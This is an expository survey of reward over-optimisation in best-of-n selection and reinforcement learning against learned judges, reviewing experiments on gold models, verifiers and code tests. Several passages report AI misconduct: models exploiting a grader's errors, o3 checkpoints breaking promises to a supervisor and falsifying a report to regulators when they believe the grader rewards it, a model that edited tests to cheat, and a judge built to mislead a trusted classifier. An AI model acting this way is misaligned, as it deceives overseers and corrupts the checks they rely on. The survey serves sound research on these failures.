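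In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two forms. In adversarial misalignment, the agent knows what the regulator will select for and acts so that the selection serves its own goal. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the agent for a high score. Reinforcement learning against a judge gives a model the same kind of incentive. The cobra effect is named after a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

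Manheim and Garrabrant show how an agent can benefit from a selection step that it doesn't control. In a best-of-n version of their example, the judge's score is again true value plus independent noise of equal variance. Suppose the base model can predict which answers the judge will overrate, and recommends a certain product only in those answers. Half of its answers then contain the recommendation, but 94% of best-of-16 winners do. For best-of-n, the share is n/(n+1). If the recommendation itself does no harm, the winners' true value is unchanged, so a developer who measured only V(n) would not notice the change.

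To aim its samples at the judge's mistakes, a model must be able to predict them, and something must lead it to act on those predictions. A base model that has never been trained against a judge, and has no information about how anyone will score its answers, meets neither condition. Its samples may still exploit the judge's mistakes, but only by accident. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

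Reinforcement learning can create both conditions. A developer who trains a model against one judge and then runs best-of-n on it, with the same judge or a similar one, is selecting among samples that training has already fitted to the judge's scoring. The factor-n limit keeps very rare answers rare, but it offers little protection here because training may have made answers that exploit the judge common before selection starts.

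In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such training makes models follow what they believe the grader wants. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents implying that the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models had inferred that the other parties shared it. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows.

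Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, which suggests that training had not simply made the model more responsive to the documents.

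They also tested a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish.

| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Model believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke about 87% of its promises before the experimenters changed its beliefs, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained on programming tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference on one point of style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared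 with 33 for the original model.

This is good evidence that a model can come to act on its beliefs about a grader. However, it comes mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run. The experimenters also supplied the beliefs, so the results don't show that a model can discover a real judge's mistakes for itself.

The experiments didn't use best-of-n, where the effect would depend on how many of the samples were aimed at the judge. In tests designed to elicit this behaviour, two of the o3 checkpoints took a final action aimed at the grader in about 40% of runs. If a judge ranked all such answers first, best-of-4 would return one about 87% of the time. If every sample was aimed at the judge in the same way, selection wouldn't change how common the behaviour was, but no choice of n could recover an answer written without the judge in mind.

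### A judge that is itself misaligned

The agent with other goals can also be the judge. An informal set of experiments with problems from the MATH benchmark tested how much damage such a judge could do while appearing to agree with a weaker, trusted one. The experimenter trained a weak classifier to tell solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones, and then built a misaligned judge with the score

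(1 − ε) × (weak classifier's score) − ε × (strong classifier's score).

The strong classifier came from a model much better at mathematics. With a small ε, the misaligned judge mostly follows the weak classifier, but when the weak classifier scores two solutions nearly equally, the judge favours the one the strong classifier scores lower. In best-of-n selection, the share of correct answers fell sharply before the winners' average score from the weak classifier dropped noticeably.

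A judge that reverses only near-ties can make many wrong choices while barely lowering the trusted classifier's average score. Suppose the gap between the two leading solutions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 point. A judge that reverses their order whenever the gap is below 0.1 does so in 10% of cases and loses an average of 0.05 points each time, or 0.005 points averaged over all cases. If it reverses gaps of up to 0.2, the reversals double and the average loss over all cases quadruples to 0.02 points.

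The experiment's misaligned judge was a formula that combined two scores. Nobody trained a model to imitate the weak classifier while working against it, so the size of ε that a real judge could get away with is unknown. Best-of-n also doesn't reproduce what happens when a model trains against such a judge. It isn't obvious why a developer would rely on an untrusted judge when the same data could train a trusted one. An untrusted base model is more likely, and it would probably have a harder task than the judge, because it would have to write subtly wrong reasoning instead of picking it from a pool.

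## Experiments scored by humans or by a larger reward model

In the early experiments on over-optimisation, human judgements served as the true measure of quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a series of models against it, each with more freedom to depart from the starting model, and one moved 250 nats away. Labellers compared the results with summaries written by the people who had posted. They liked the lightly trained models' summaries better than the starting model's. With heavier training, their preference fell short of the reward model's prediction and then declined, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

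Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, a shift of only 6.6 nats. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Summary quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE was a weak judge even before optimisation, agreeing with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised model. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, it agreed with them about half the time, no better than chance.

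*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested best-of-n on longer answers, which a model wrote after searching the web. People preferred the answer a reward model scored highest out of 64 to an unselected one 68% of the time. They also preferred it to human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred the model's answers to the original model's only 58% of the time, although training had moved it further from the original (a KL divergence of about 12 nats, compared with at most 3.2 for best-of-64).

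Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning partly because 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites, and the reward model could then judge the results in hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on unselected and best-of-n answers, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

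Human scoring is expensive. Measuring a preference rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, and a curve needs that many at every n. Nakano and colleagues therefore used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to estimate how people would rate the selected samples. Its estimates closely matched people's preferences up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate those preferences at larger n, because selection would eventually favour samples that the second model also overrated.

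### The gold-model experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained judges of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons to test the judges. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no random noise. They set the base model's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to have a variance of 1.

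For best-of-n, a simple formula described the average gold score of the winners:

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are numbers fitted for each judge. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Only then did they run best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. This is much better evidence than a close fit to data already in hand, since many curves that agree up to 6 nats would disagree at 10.

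The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β),

where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.) The curve is a parabola, so it returns to zero at twice the d of the peak, or four times the KL divergence.

The table uses invented values, with α = 1 and two values of β.

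| n | 6 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.96 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| Gold score, β = 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Gold score, β = 0.125 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.91 |

For the first judge, the gain peaks at n = 147, but six samples give about three quarters of the peak gain. At n = 1,000 the gain is only 5% below the peak, a drop that an experimenter with human labels could easily miss. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 4 nats to 16. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples to reach that point, so this kind of over-optimisation is a theoretical concern for such a judge.

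The parabola could come from a true value that is quadratic in the judge's score. If a judge's scores are normally distributed, the winner's average score is about 1.3 standard deviations for each unit of d, at any n from 2 to 60,000. A gold score that is roughly quadratic in d is then roughly quadratic in the judge's score too, as in the earlier example where true value was x − 0.2x² and the judge scored by x. The formula can't hold for all n if true value is bounded, because it falls without limit as n grows and V(n) can't.

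### Judge size, training data and generator size

When Gao and colleagues held the generator and the data constant, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the judge's number of parameters. Larger judges had a smaller β, and Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from the judge's size.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold may be peculiar to their set-up, because larger judges did not reach it with much less data, contrary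 to some of OpenAI's other internal results.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used newer models to measure the effect of the amount of training data. They trained judges of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, and measured proxy and gold scores in standard deviations. At n = 64, the gold score failed to match 42% of the gain in proxy score with 5,000 pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Normally distributed noise alone would produce these figures if the judges' scores correlated with the gold score at 0.58, 0.75 and 0.83, respectively. The gold score was still higher than at n = 1, so these figures show only that it lagged behind the proxy score.

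Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes they tried, and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The larger generator wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

They also found weak evidence that two judges with equal validation loss hold up equally well under selection, whatever their size and data. If that held generally, a developer could choose a judge by its accuracy on held-out pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found otherwise when judges were used to train a model. They trained models to write stories with an online form of DPO, in which a judge ranks fresh pairs of the model's outputs. Judges that reasoned before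 giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs than judges that answered at once, yet they produced models with a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better model than a later version with 82.3%. Larger judges still helped, even when they were larger than the model being trained. Among the judges that answered at once, the one with 14 billion parameters produced the best 4-billion-parameter model.

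### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula:

gold score = d(α − β log d).

The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A developer who compared the two methods only by KL divergence might therefore conclude that reinforcement learning over-optimises less.

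The difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n narrows when optimisation is measured by the proxy score. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but then peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had reported a similar result with human labellers, who rated the two methods' summaries about equally at equal average proxy scores, though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point.

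KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods because it counts every change in a model's answers, whether or not the change affects quality. Suppose the base model chooses between British and American spelling at random for ten words in an answer, and training makes it always choose British. That adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, more than best-of-1,000 does, and a reader might not notice. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out, a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour greatly while adding little KL divergence. Best-of-n makes only changes that the judge rewards, while reinforcement learning also changes much else. Gao and colleagues said on the LessWrong forum that they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did. It remains useful for comparing runs of a single method.

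They also tried the usual KL penalty. It let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Wang and colleagues found that the gold score levelled off during reinforcement learning with a penalty, even though 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score did not appear in the gold score. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. The two results are compatible, since stopping a model early enough leaves it near its peak gold score.

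### What α and β stand for

Gao and colleagues connect their formula to the variants of Goodhart's law. If the judge's error is normally distributed and independent of true value, the gold score is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, and the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. Regressional Goodhart would then lower α and leave β at zero. Their curves bend, so there must be another cause. They expect it to be mainly extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the judge was trained on. If so, larger judges have a smaller β because they handle unfamiliar answers better.

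The interpretation of α is reasonable for best-of-n, but β could reflect several effects. Even with no unfamiliar answers, the curve also turns down if the error is heavy-tailed, or if it is normally distributed with a wider spread for bad answers. In the forum discussion, Gao and colleagues agreed that only part of the regressional effect separates cleanly and called the rest "a bit blurry".

For reinforcement learning, even α is hard to interpret. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would change α by an amount that depends on β, so α can't represent the judge's random error alone. A single α also worked for judges of every size under reinforcement learning, whereas under best-of-n it varied with size. Random error is a property of the judge, so we would expect it to appear under both methods.

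Gao and colleagues did not run two tests that would help interpret α and β. First, if scores and true values are jointly normal, α for best-of-n should be about 1.3 times the correlation between proxy and gold scores, which a tester can measure on unselected answers. Second, one could train two judges on equal numbers of additional comparisons, one on random pairs and the other on pairs from the top of the judge's own ranking. If unfamiliarity causes the downturn, the second judge should have a much smaller β. Separately, if the gold score falls below the base model's average, error that is independent of a bounded true value can't fully explain the downturn.

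### The gold model as a proxy

The main objection to this design is that the gold model is itself a reward model and makes errors. Gao and colleagues give the answers selected from different numbers of samples, n, for one riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The selected answer was "A sponge" at n = 10, a sentence about a tornado at n = 100, and a description of a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" at n = 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so the experiment counted a wrong answer as better than the right one.

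Averaging over many questions would remove most of the gold model's random mistakes, but not the mistakes it shares with the judge. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model, the judges and the generators all belonged to the GPT-3 family. If the gold model and a judge both overrate confident nonsense, selecting for it raises both scores, and the measured peak comes too late or not at all. Gao and colleagues list this possibility among their limitations. The judges also had an unusually easy task, because they were learning noise-free judgements from a model much like themselves. Both problems make the judges look safer than they would if people scored the answers.

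The objection doesn't undermine the basic finding, since Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human labellers. It matters most for numerical results, such as the position of a peak or the size of β, and less for comparisons between judges. A ranking of judges may still hold if a fault in the gold model affects them all equally, but not if it favours some of them.

Raychev and colleagues may have met the second kind of fault. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It belonged to the same Qwen3 family as the judges, and it gave its verdicts without reasoning, as did the judges that performed better in the experiment. They checked two of their settings with another, larger Qwen3 model, which preferred the stories from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons. They call the check inconclusive,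 and it does leave open which kind of judge is better. But the gold model's ratings imply about 60 wins out of 80 on the usual Elo scale, so the gold model probably exaggerated the difference.

Sharing a dataset can cause the same problem as sharing a model family. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a best-of-n test with up to 405 samples, in which an ordinary Bradley–Terry judge ended with the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores of the three judges. The gold model and the judges appear to have learned from the same collection of feedback, so the test would miss any errors they all learned from it. Several other tests of remedies, including ensembles of judges, use a gold model in the same way.

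Wang and colleagues took more care, averaging two gold models built on different families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and checking them against judges from a third and a fourth family. The two gold models agreed on 91.4% of a sample of pairs, and the outside judges agreed with the gold average on 85% to 87%. The higher agreement between the gold models may partly reflect shared errors, since both come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of reward models.

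Even with a good gold model, the gold score covers only the prompts in the experiment. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the gold score levelled off while the models' behaviour on other questions changed a great deal. Models trained against a Llama judge learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it, and the share of plain factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10–21% to 67–98%. Models trained against a Qwen judge invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 83–95% of cases before training and 97–100% afterwards. The gold-score prompts rarely contained such questions.

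### How much selection a set of comparisons supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one for the gain that M comparisons can support within a KL budget of K nats.

Their argument starts from a simplified model in which the true values of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer. The best of m normal draws is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so the data limit the gain however hard one selects. The KL budget sets a limit of its own, √(2K). Together,

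gain ≤ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}) standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also show that choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which reveals their full ranking, comes close to this limit. For large budgets, the gain is about √(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Under this law, data has steeply diminishing returns. If every answer suits every prompt, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

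To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A Qwen3 generator wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts, and recorded each judge's highest average gold score. They then fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to the results for ten judges of each size.

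For the smallest judges, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. It fit nearly as well when label noise reversed about a third of the verdicts, and when a smoother reweighting of the samples replaced best-of-n. It also held even though the gold scores weren't normally distributed on any of the four prompts examined.

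There is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that they follow the square root of log M. A curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest judges, and slightly more than the proposed curve when the labels were noisy. The square root predicted significantly better for the two larger sizes with clean labels. The two curves are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles over this range of M, so its square root is close to a straight line in log M. The fitted curve also has a free constant a, which the theory doesn't contain.

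The curve also combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts, because the experimenters increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts may therefore gain less.

The law is also a loose guide to choosing n. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM) and warn that a larger one risks over-optimisation. But over-optimisation can't occur in their theorem, because the judge they construct gives each answer its expected true value given the comparisons, so selecting harder eventually stops helping but never does harm. Their upper and lower limits on the gain differ by a factor of about √2, which corresponds to a factor of two in KL divergence. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the point at which selecting harder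 stops helping lies between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. For best-of-n, that range runs from about 2,000 samples to 1.6 million.

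## Experiments where answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, experimenters can usually check an answer without a second reward model. A script compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the program on test inputs. True value is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and V(n) is the accuracy of the selected answers. This also removes the risk that a gold model makes the same mistakes as the judge. The labels take little effort to produce, so experimenters can mark every sample in a large pool.

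The checks also have weaknesses. Comparing final answers ignores the reasoning, so a flawed solution that reaches the right number counts as correct. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A script that looks for the answer in a set format may reject a correct answer in another format. Unit tests try only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on others. These faults distort V(n) most when the judge prefers answers that are unusually likely to trigger them.

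### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example of a peak in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that many later experiments reuse. They fine-tuned a generator from the GPT-3 family on 7,500 of the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution by its final answer. They then trained a verifier on these marks to predict whether a solution was right. On new problems, the system returned the solution with the highest verifier score. With 100 samples per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

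The accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter system improved up to about 400 samples and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". But the generator had never trained against the verifier, so extremal Goodhart is a better description. The decline began when selection reached roughly the top 0.25% of the verifier's ranking. The main experiments used 100 samples, a point at which adding more still improved accuracy.

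With 3,200 samples, taking a vote among about the top 30 solutions worked best. Since correct solutions necessarily have the same answer, this suggests that the wrong solutions near the top often had different answers from one another.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used a weak check as the judge and a stronger one as the ground truth. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. The researchers ran the fuller tests on programs that had passed the original ones. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because their lists contained only whole numbers.

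Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the original tests but failed the fuller ones. Resampling can't remove these false positives, so they limit how much it can help. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, its accuracy can't exceed 80% however many attempts it makes, and a stronger model that is correct 85% of the time on its first attempt will still be more accurate.

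Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They simulated a system that returns the first program to pass the original HumanEval tests. The system earned 1 point for a correct program, lost a fixed number of points for a wrong one, and scored 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

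If a right program earns 1, a wrong one incurs a penalty of c, and returning nothing earns 0, then returning a passing program is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. Early attempts solve the easy tasks, so later ones go to hard tasks, where a passing program is less likely to be right. Suppose that 80% of tasks are easy, that 90% of attempts at them are right, and that the tests reject the rest. On the hard tasks, 1% of attempts are right and another 2% are wrong but pass. With a penalty of 4, the average reward then peaks at 0.76 after two attempts and falls to 0.33 by 200.

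This decline has a different cause from the one in best-of-n. The tests only accept or reject, and the system stops at the first program they accept. If a wrong program counts as no worse than no program, extra attempts can never lower the reward. The low optimal number of attempts therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong program, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for any real application. The optimum also varied between models. For the Code Llama models, false positives became more common only gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

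If the researchers had graded the programs with the same tests that selected them, this weak check would have hidden the problem, because every false positive would have counted as a success.

### Four reward models on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n at much larger n. They repeatedly drew random subsets of up to 8,192 answers from large pools and measured the accuracy of the selected answers. One of their judges was OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project. When it selected answers to GSM8K questions, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n grew, while the scores it gave the selected answers kept rising.

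The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy between n = 1 and n = 8,192, as a percentage of the base model's accuracy.

| Base model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-based judge (2B) | Llama-based judge (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

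With OASST as the judge, selecting from 8,192 samples gave lower accuracy than returning the first one. The other three judges still improved accuracy at that n for every base model. Huang and colleagues ran the same comparison on a harder mathematics set, MATH, and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. Across all 44 combinations of task, base model and judge, accuracy ended below the base model's in nine. All nine used OASST, and some of the losses were small enough to be noise.

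These results don't establish that larger judges are safe, because the four judges differed in developer and underlying model as well as size. On MATH, the Llama-based judge beat the larger ArmoRM for every base model tested. The figures also compare only the two ends of each curve, so a judge that finishes well above the base model may still have passed its peak.

### Sixty-five pairings of judge and task

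Gui and colleagues (October 2026) looked for decline across a wider range of judges. They used a public collection covering five tasks, with about 500 prompts per task and 32 answers per prompt. The tasks were MATH, GPQA (science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MBPP+ (programming) and instruction-following. Four models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, had written the answers. Thirteen reward models scored them, which gave 65 pairings of judge and task.

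For each pairing, Gui and colleagues compared the average correctness of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. The top four had the higher average in 59 pairings, and the other six pairings were all on MBPP+.

| Judge on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Top eighth compared with average (points) | Peak n | Loss from peak to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
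| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy as the number of samples grew. Selecting with Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-7B or Starling-7B lowered accuracy from the first extra sample. Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B also showed losses, but these were too small to be convincing after Gui and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

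Three of the thirteen judges clearly did harm from the start, so no amount of selection with them would have helped. This is a different problem from over-optimisation that follows an initial gain. Starling-7B ranked so many pairs the wrong way round that reversing its scores would have made it a better judge. Nemotron-340B was the largest of the thirteen, so its size did not prevent the harm.

The wrong programs in the top eighth were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included explanatory text outside the code, but they were less likely to contain examples or assertions that might have exposed an error. This fits a judge that rewards a polished appearance, though the comparison can't show that these features caused the high scores. Some of the programs counted as wrong may also have been reasonable. Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks in HumanEval and MBPP are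 often ambiguous about unusual inputs, so a program that follows a sensible reading of the task can fail the fuller tests.

Failure depended on both the judge and the model that wrote the programs. On programs by Llama-3-8B, the top eighth of Eurus-RM-7B's ranking was 13.0 points better than average. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, it was 12.7 points worse, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between its peak and n = 32. The other five judges in the table also did well on programs by some models and badly on programs by others. A developer who changes the base model therefore needs to retest the judge, even if the task stays the same.

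### The decline on MATH-500

Gui and colleagues' own pools of 256 answers allowed a longer test. Four reward models scored answers to MATH-500 and GSM8K with and without the questions, giving sixteen conditions. The only clear decline was the one described earlier, when Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without their questions.

With the question present, seven of the eight curves peaked before n = 256, but none had lost more than 0.7 points by the end, so they look like plateaus. But the uncertainty is large enough that one of the MATH-500 curves could have fallen by as much as 2.8 points.

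The controls did not establish what caused the clear decline. The placeholder test suggested that the change of format was responsible. Gui and colleagues also showed the judge each answer with a question from a different problem. The share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 74% to 61%, but accuracy dropped only 1.0 point after its peak, which could be noise. On GSM8K, the same judge ranked just 57% of pairs correctly when it was not shown the question, and accuracy dropped only 0.2 points. Poor ranking was therefore not enough to produce a clear decline.

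In the answer-only format, each answer appeared as if a user had written it, which may have distorted the judge's ranking. Part of the change in measured accuracy may also come from the judge's formatting preferences, because the check looked for the final answer in a marked box. The judge's top 1% of answers were 2.6 points less likely than the rest to contain a box when the judge did not see the question, and 8.4 points more likely when it did. However, an answer without a box may also be unfinished or wrong.

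### How common decline is

Six of the 65 pairings showed a decline, and all six were among the thirteen on code, so the overall proportion depends on the mix of tasks. The thirteen judges scored the same programs, which makes the six declines weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be. The count also changes slightly with the definition of decline. Using the top sixteenth of the ranking adds a pairing on GPQA, and using the top quarter removes the one with Eurus-RM-7B.

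The main limitation is that the pools contained only 32 answers. At that size, the judge in the earlier example, which gives its top score to one worthless answer in 1,000, would return such an answer on only 3% of prompts, and the benefits of selection would easily hide the damage. If Cobbe and colleagues had stopped at 32 samples, they would not have seen the decline after 400. The 59 sound pairings therefore show that selection among a few dozen answers usually helps, but not that it would still help with several hundred.

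Within that range, a simple test of ranking accuracy would have given good warning. Gui and colleagues split each pairing's prompts into two halves and used one half to predict whether a smaller n would help on the other. A smaller n clearly helped in nine of the 130 cases. They measured each predictor by how often it would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen one of these nine than to a randomly chosen other case. The correctness of the top eighth did so 98.3% of the time and ordinary ranking accuracy 97.2%, a difference well within the noise. All six judges in the table ranked fewer than 54% of pairs correctly on MBPP+, so a developer could have spotted the problem without checking the top of the ranking separately.

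This may not hold at larger n, where faults too rare to affect ranking accuracy begin to matter. Yu, Wu and Block saw accuracy on school arithmetic fall by almost eight points between its peak and n = 512, whereas Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on the same kind of problem up to n = 256. The studies' different judges, as well as their different values of n, may explain the discrepancy.

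There is little evidence about current judges. The answers in the 65 pairings came from 2024 models, and Huang and colleagues used small reward models from about the same time. A better judge makes fewer common mistakes, which should move any peak to a larger n, but these experiments can't show how far.

### Search guided by a verifier

A verifier can also select among partial solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a search in which the generator proposes eight next steps for each partial solution and the verifier keeps the eighth of all candidates that it scores highest. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

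Each round of this kind of search can make a partial solution up to eight times as likely, and these increases multiply. After five rounds, a complete solution may be up to 8⁵, or about 33,000, times as likely as under the generator alone. Best-of-n would need about 33,000 samples to allow the same increase, while a search that keeps one partial solution at a time needs only 40 candidate steps.

Yu, Li and Wang compared search with repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators and counting a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was right. On GSM8K, search with a verifier that checks individual steps was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with a verifier that predicts the final outcome fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20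 points at 32.

This comparison makes repeated sampling look better than it would be in practice, because a real system must pick one of its 32 solutions, and only a perfect judge would always pick a right one. Search also continued to improve as it produced more solutions, though more slowly. A second test bears more directly on over-optimisation. The researchers kept eight partial solutions each round but chose them from more candidates. This stricter selection did not improve the results, and in some cases made them worse.

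The verifier caused most of the failures. In 77% to 89% of the problems it failed to solve, outcome-guided search had at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Search fell further behind on unfamiliar problems. On the hardest level of MATH, search with 32 solutions trailed by 24 points when training had included problems of that level, and by 33 points when it had not.

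### Proofs and long attempts

A written proof has no single number to check, so experimenters rely on human graders. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had judges choose among 16 proofs and scored the chosen proofs from 0 to 7. A judge that could only mark proofs right or wrong chose proofs that averaged 2.48. The proofs chosen by their best judge averaged 4.14, and choosing by the experts' marks would have given 4.62.

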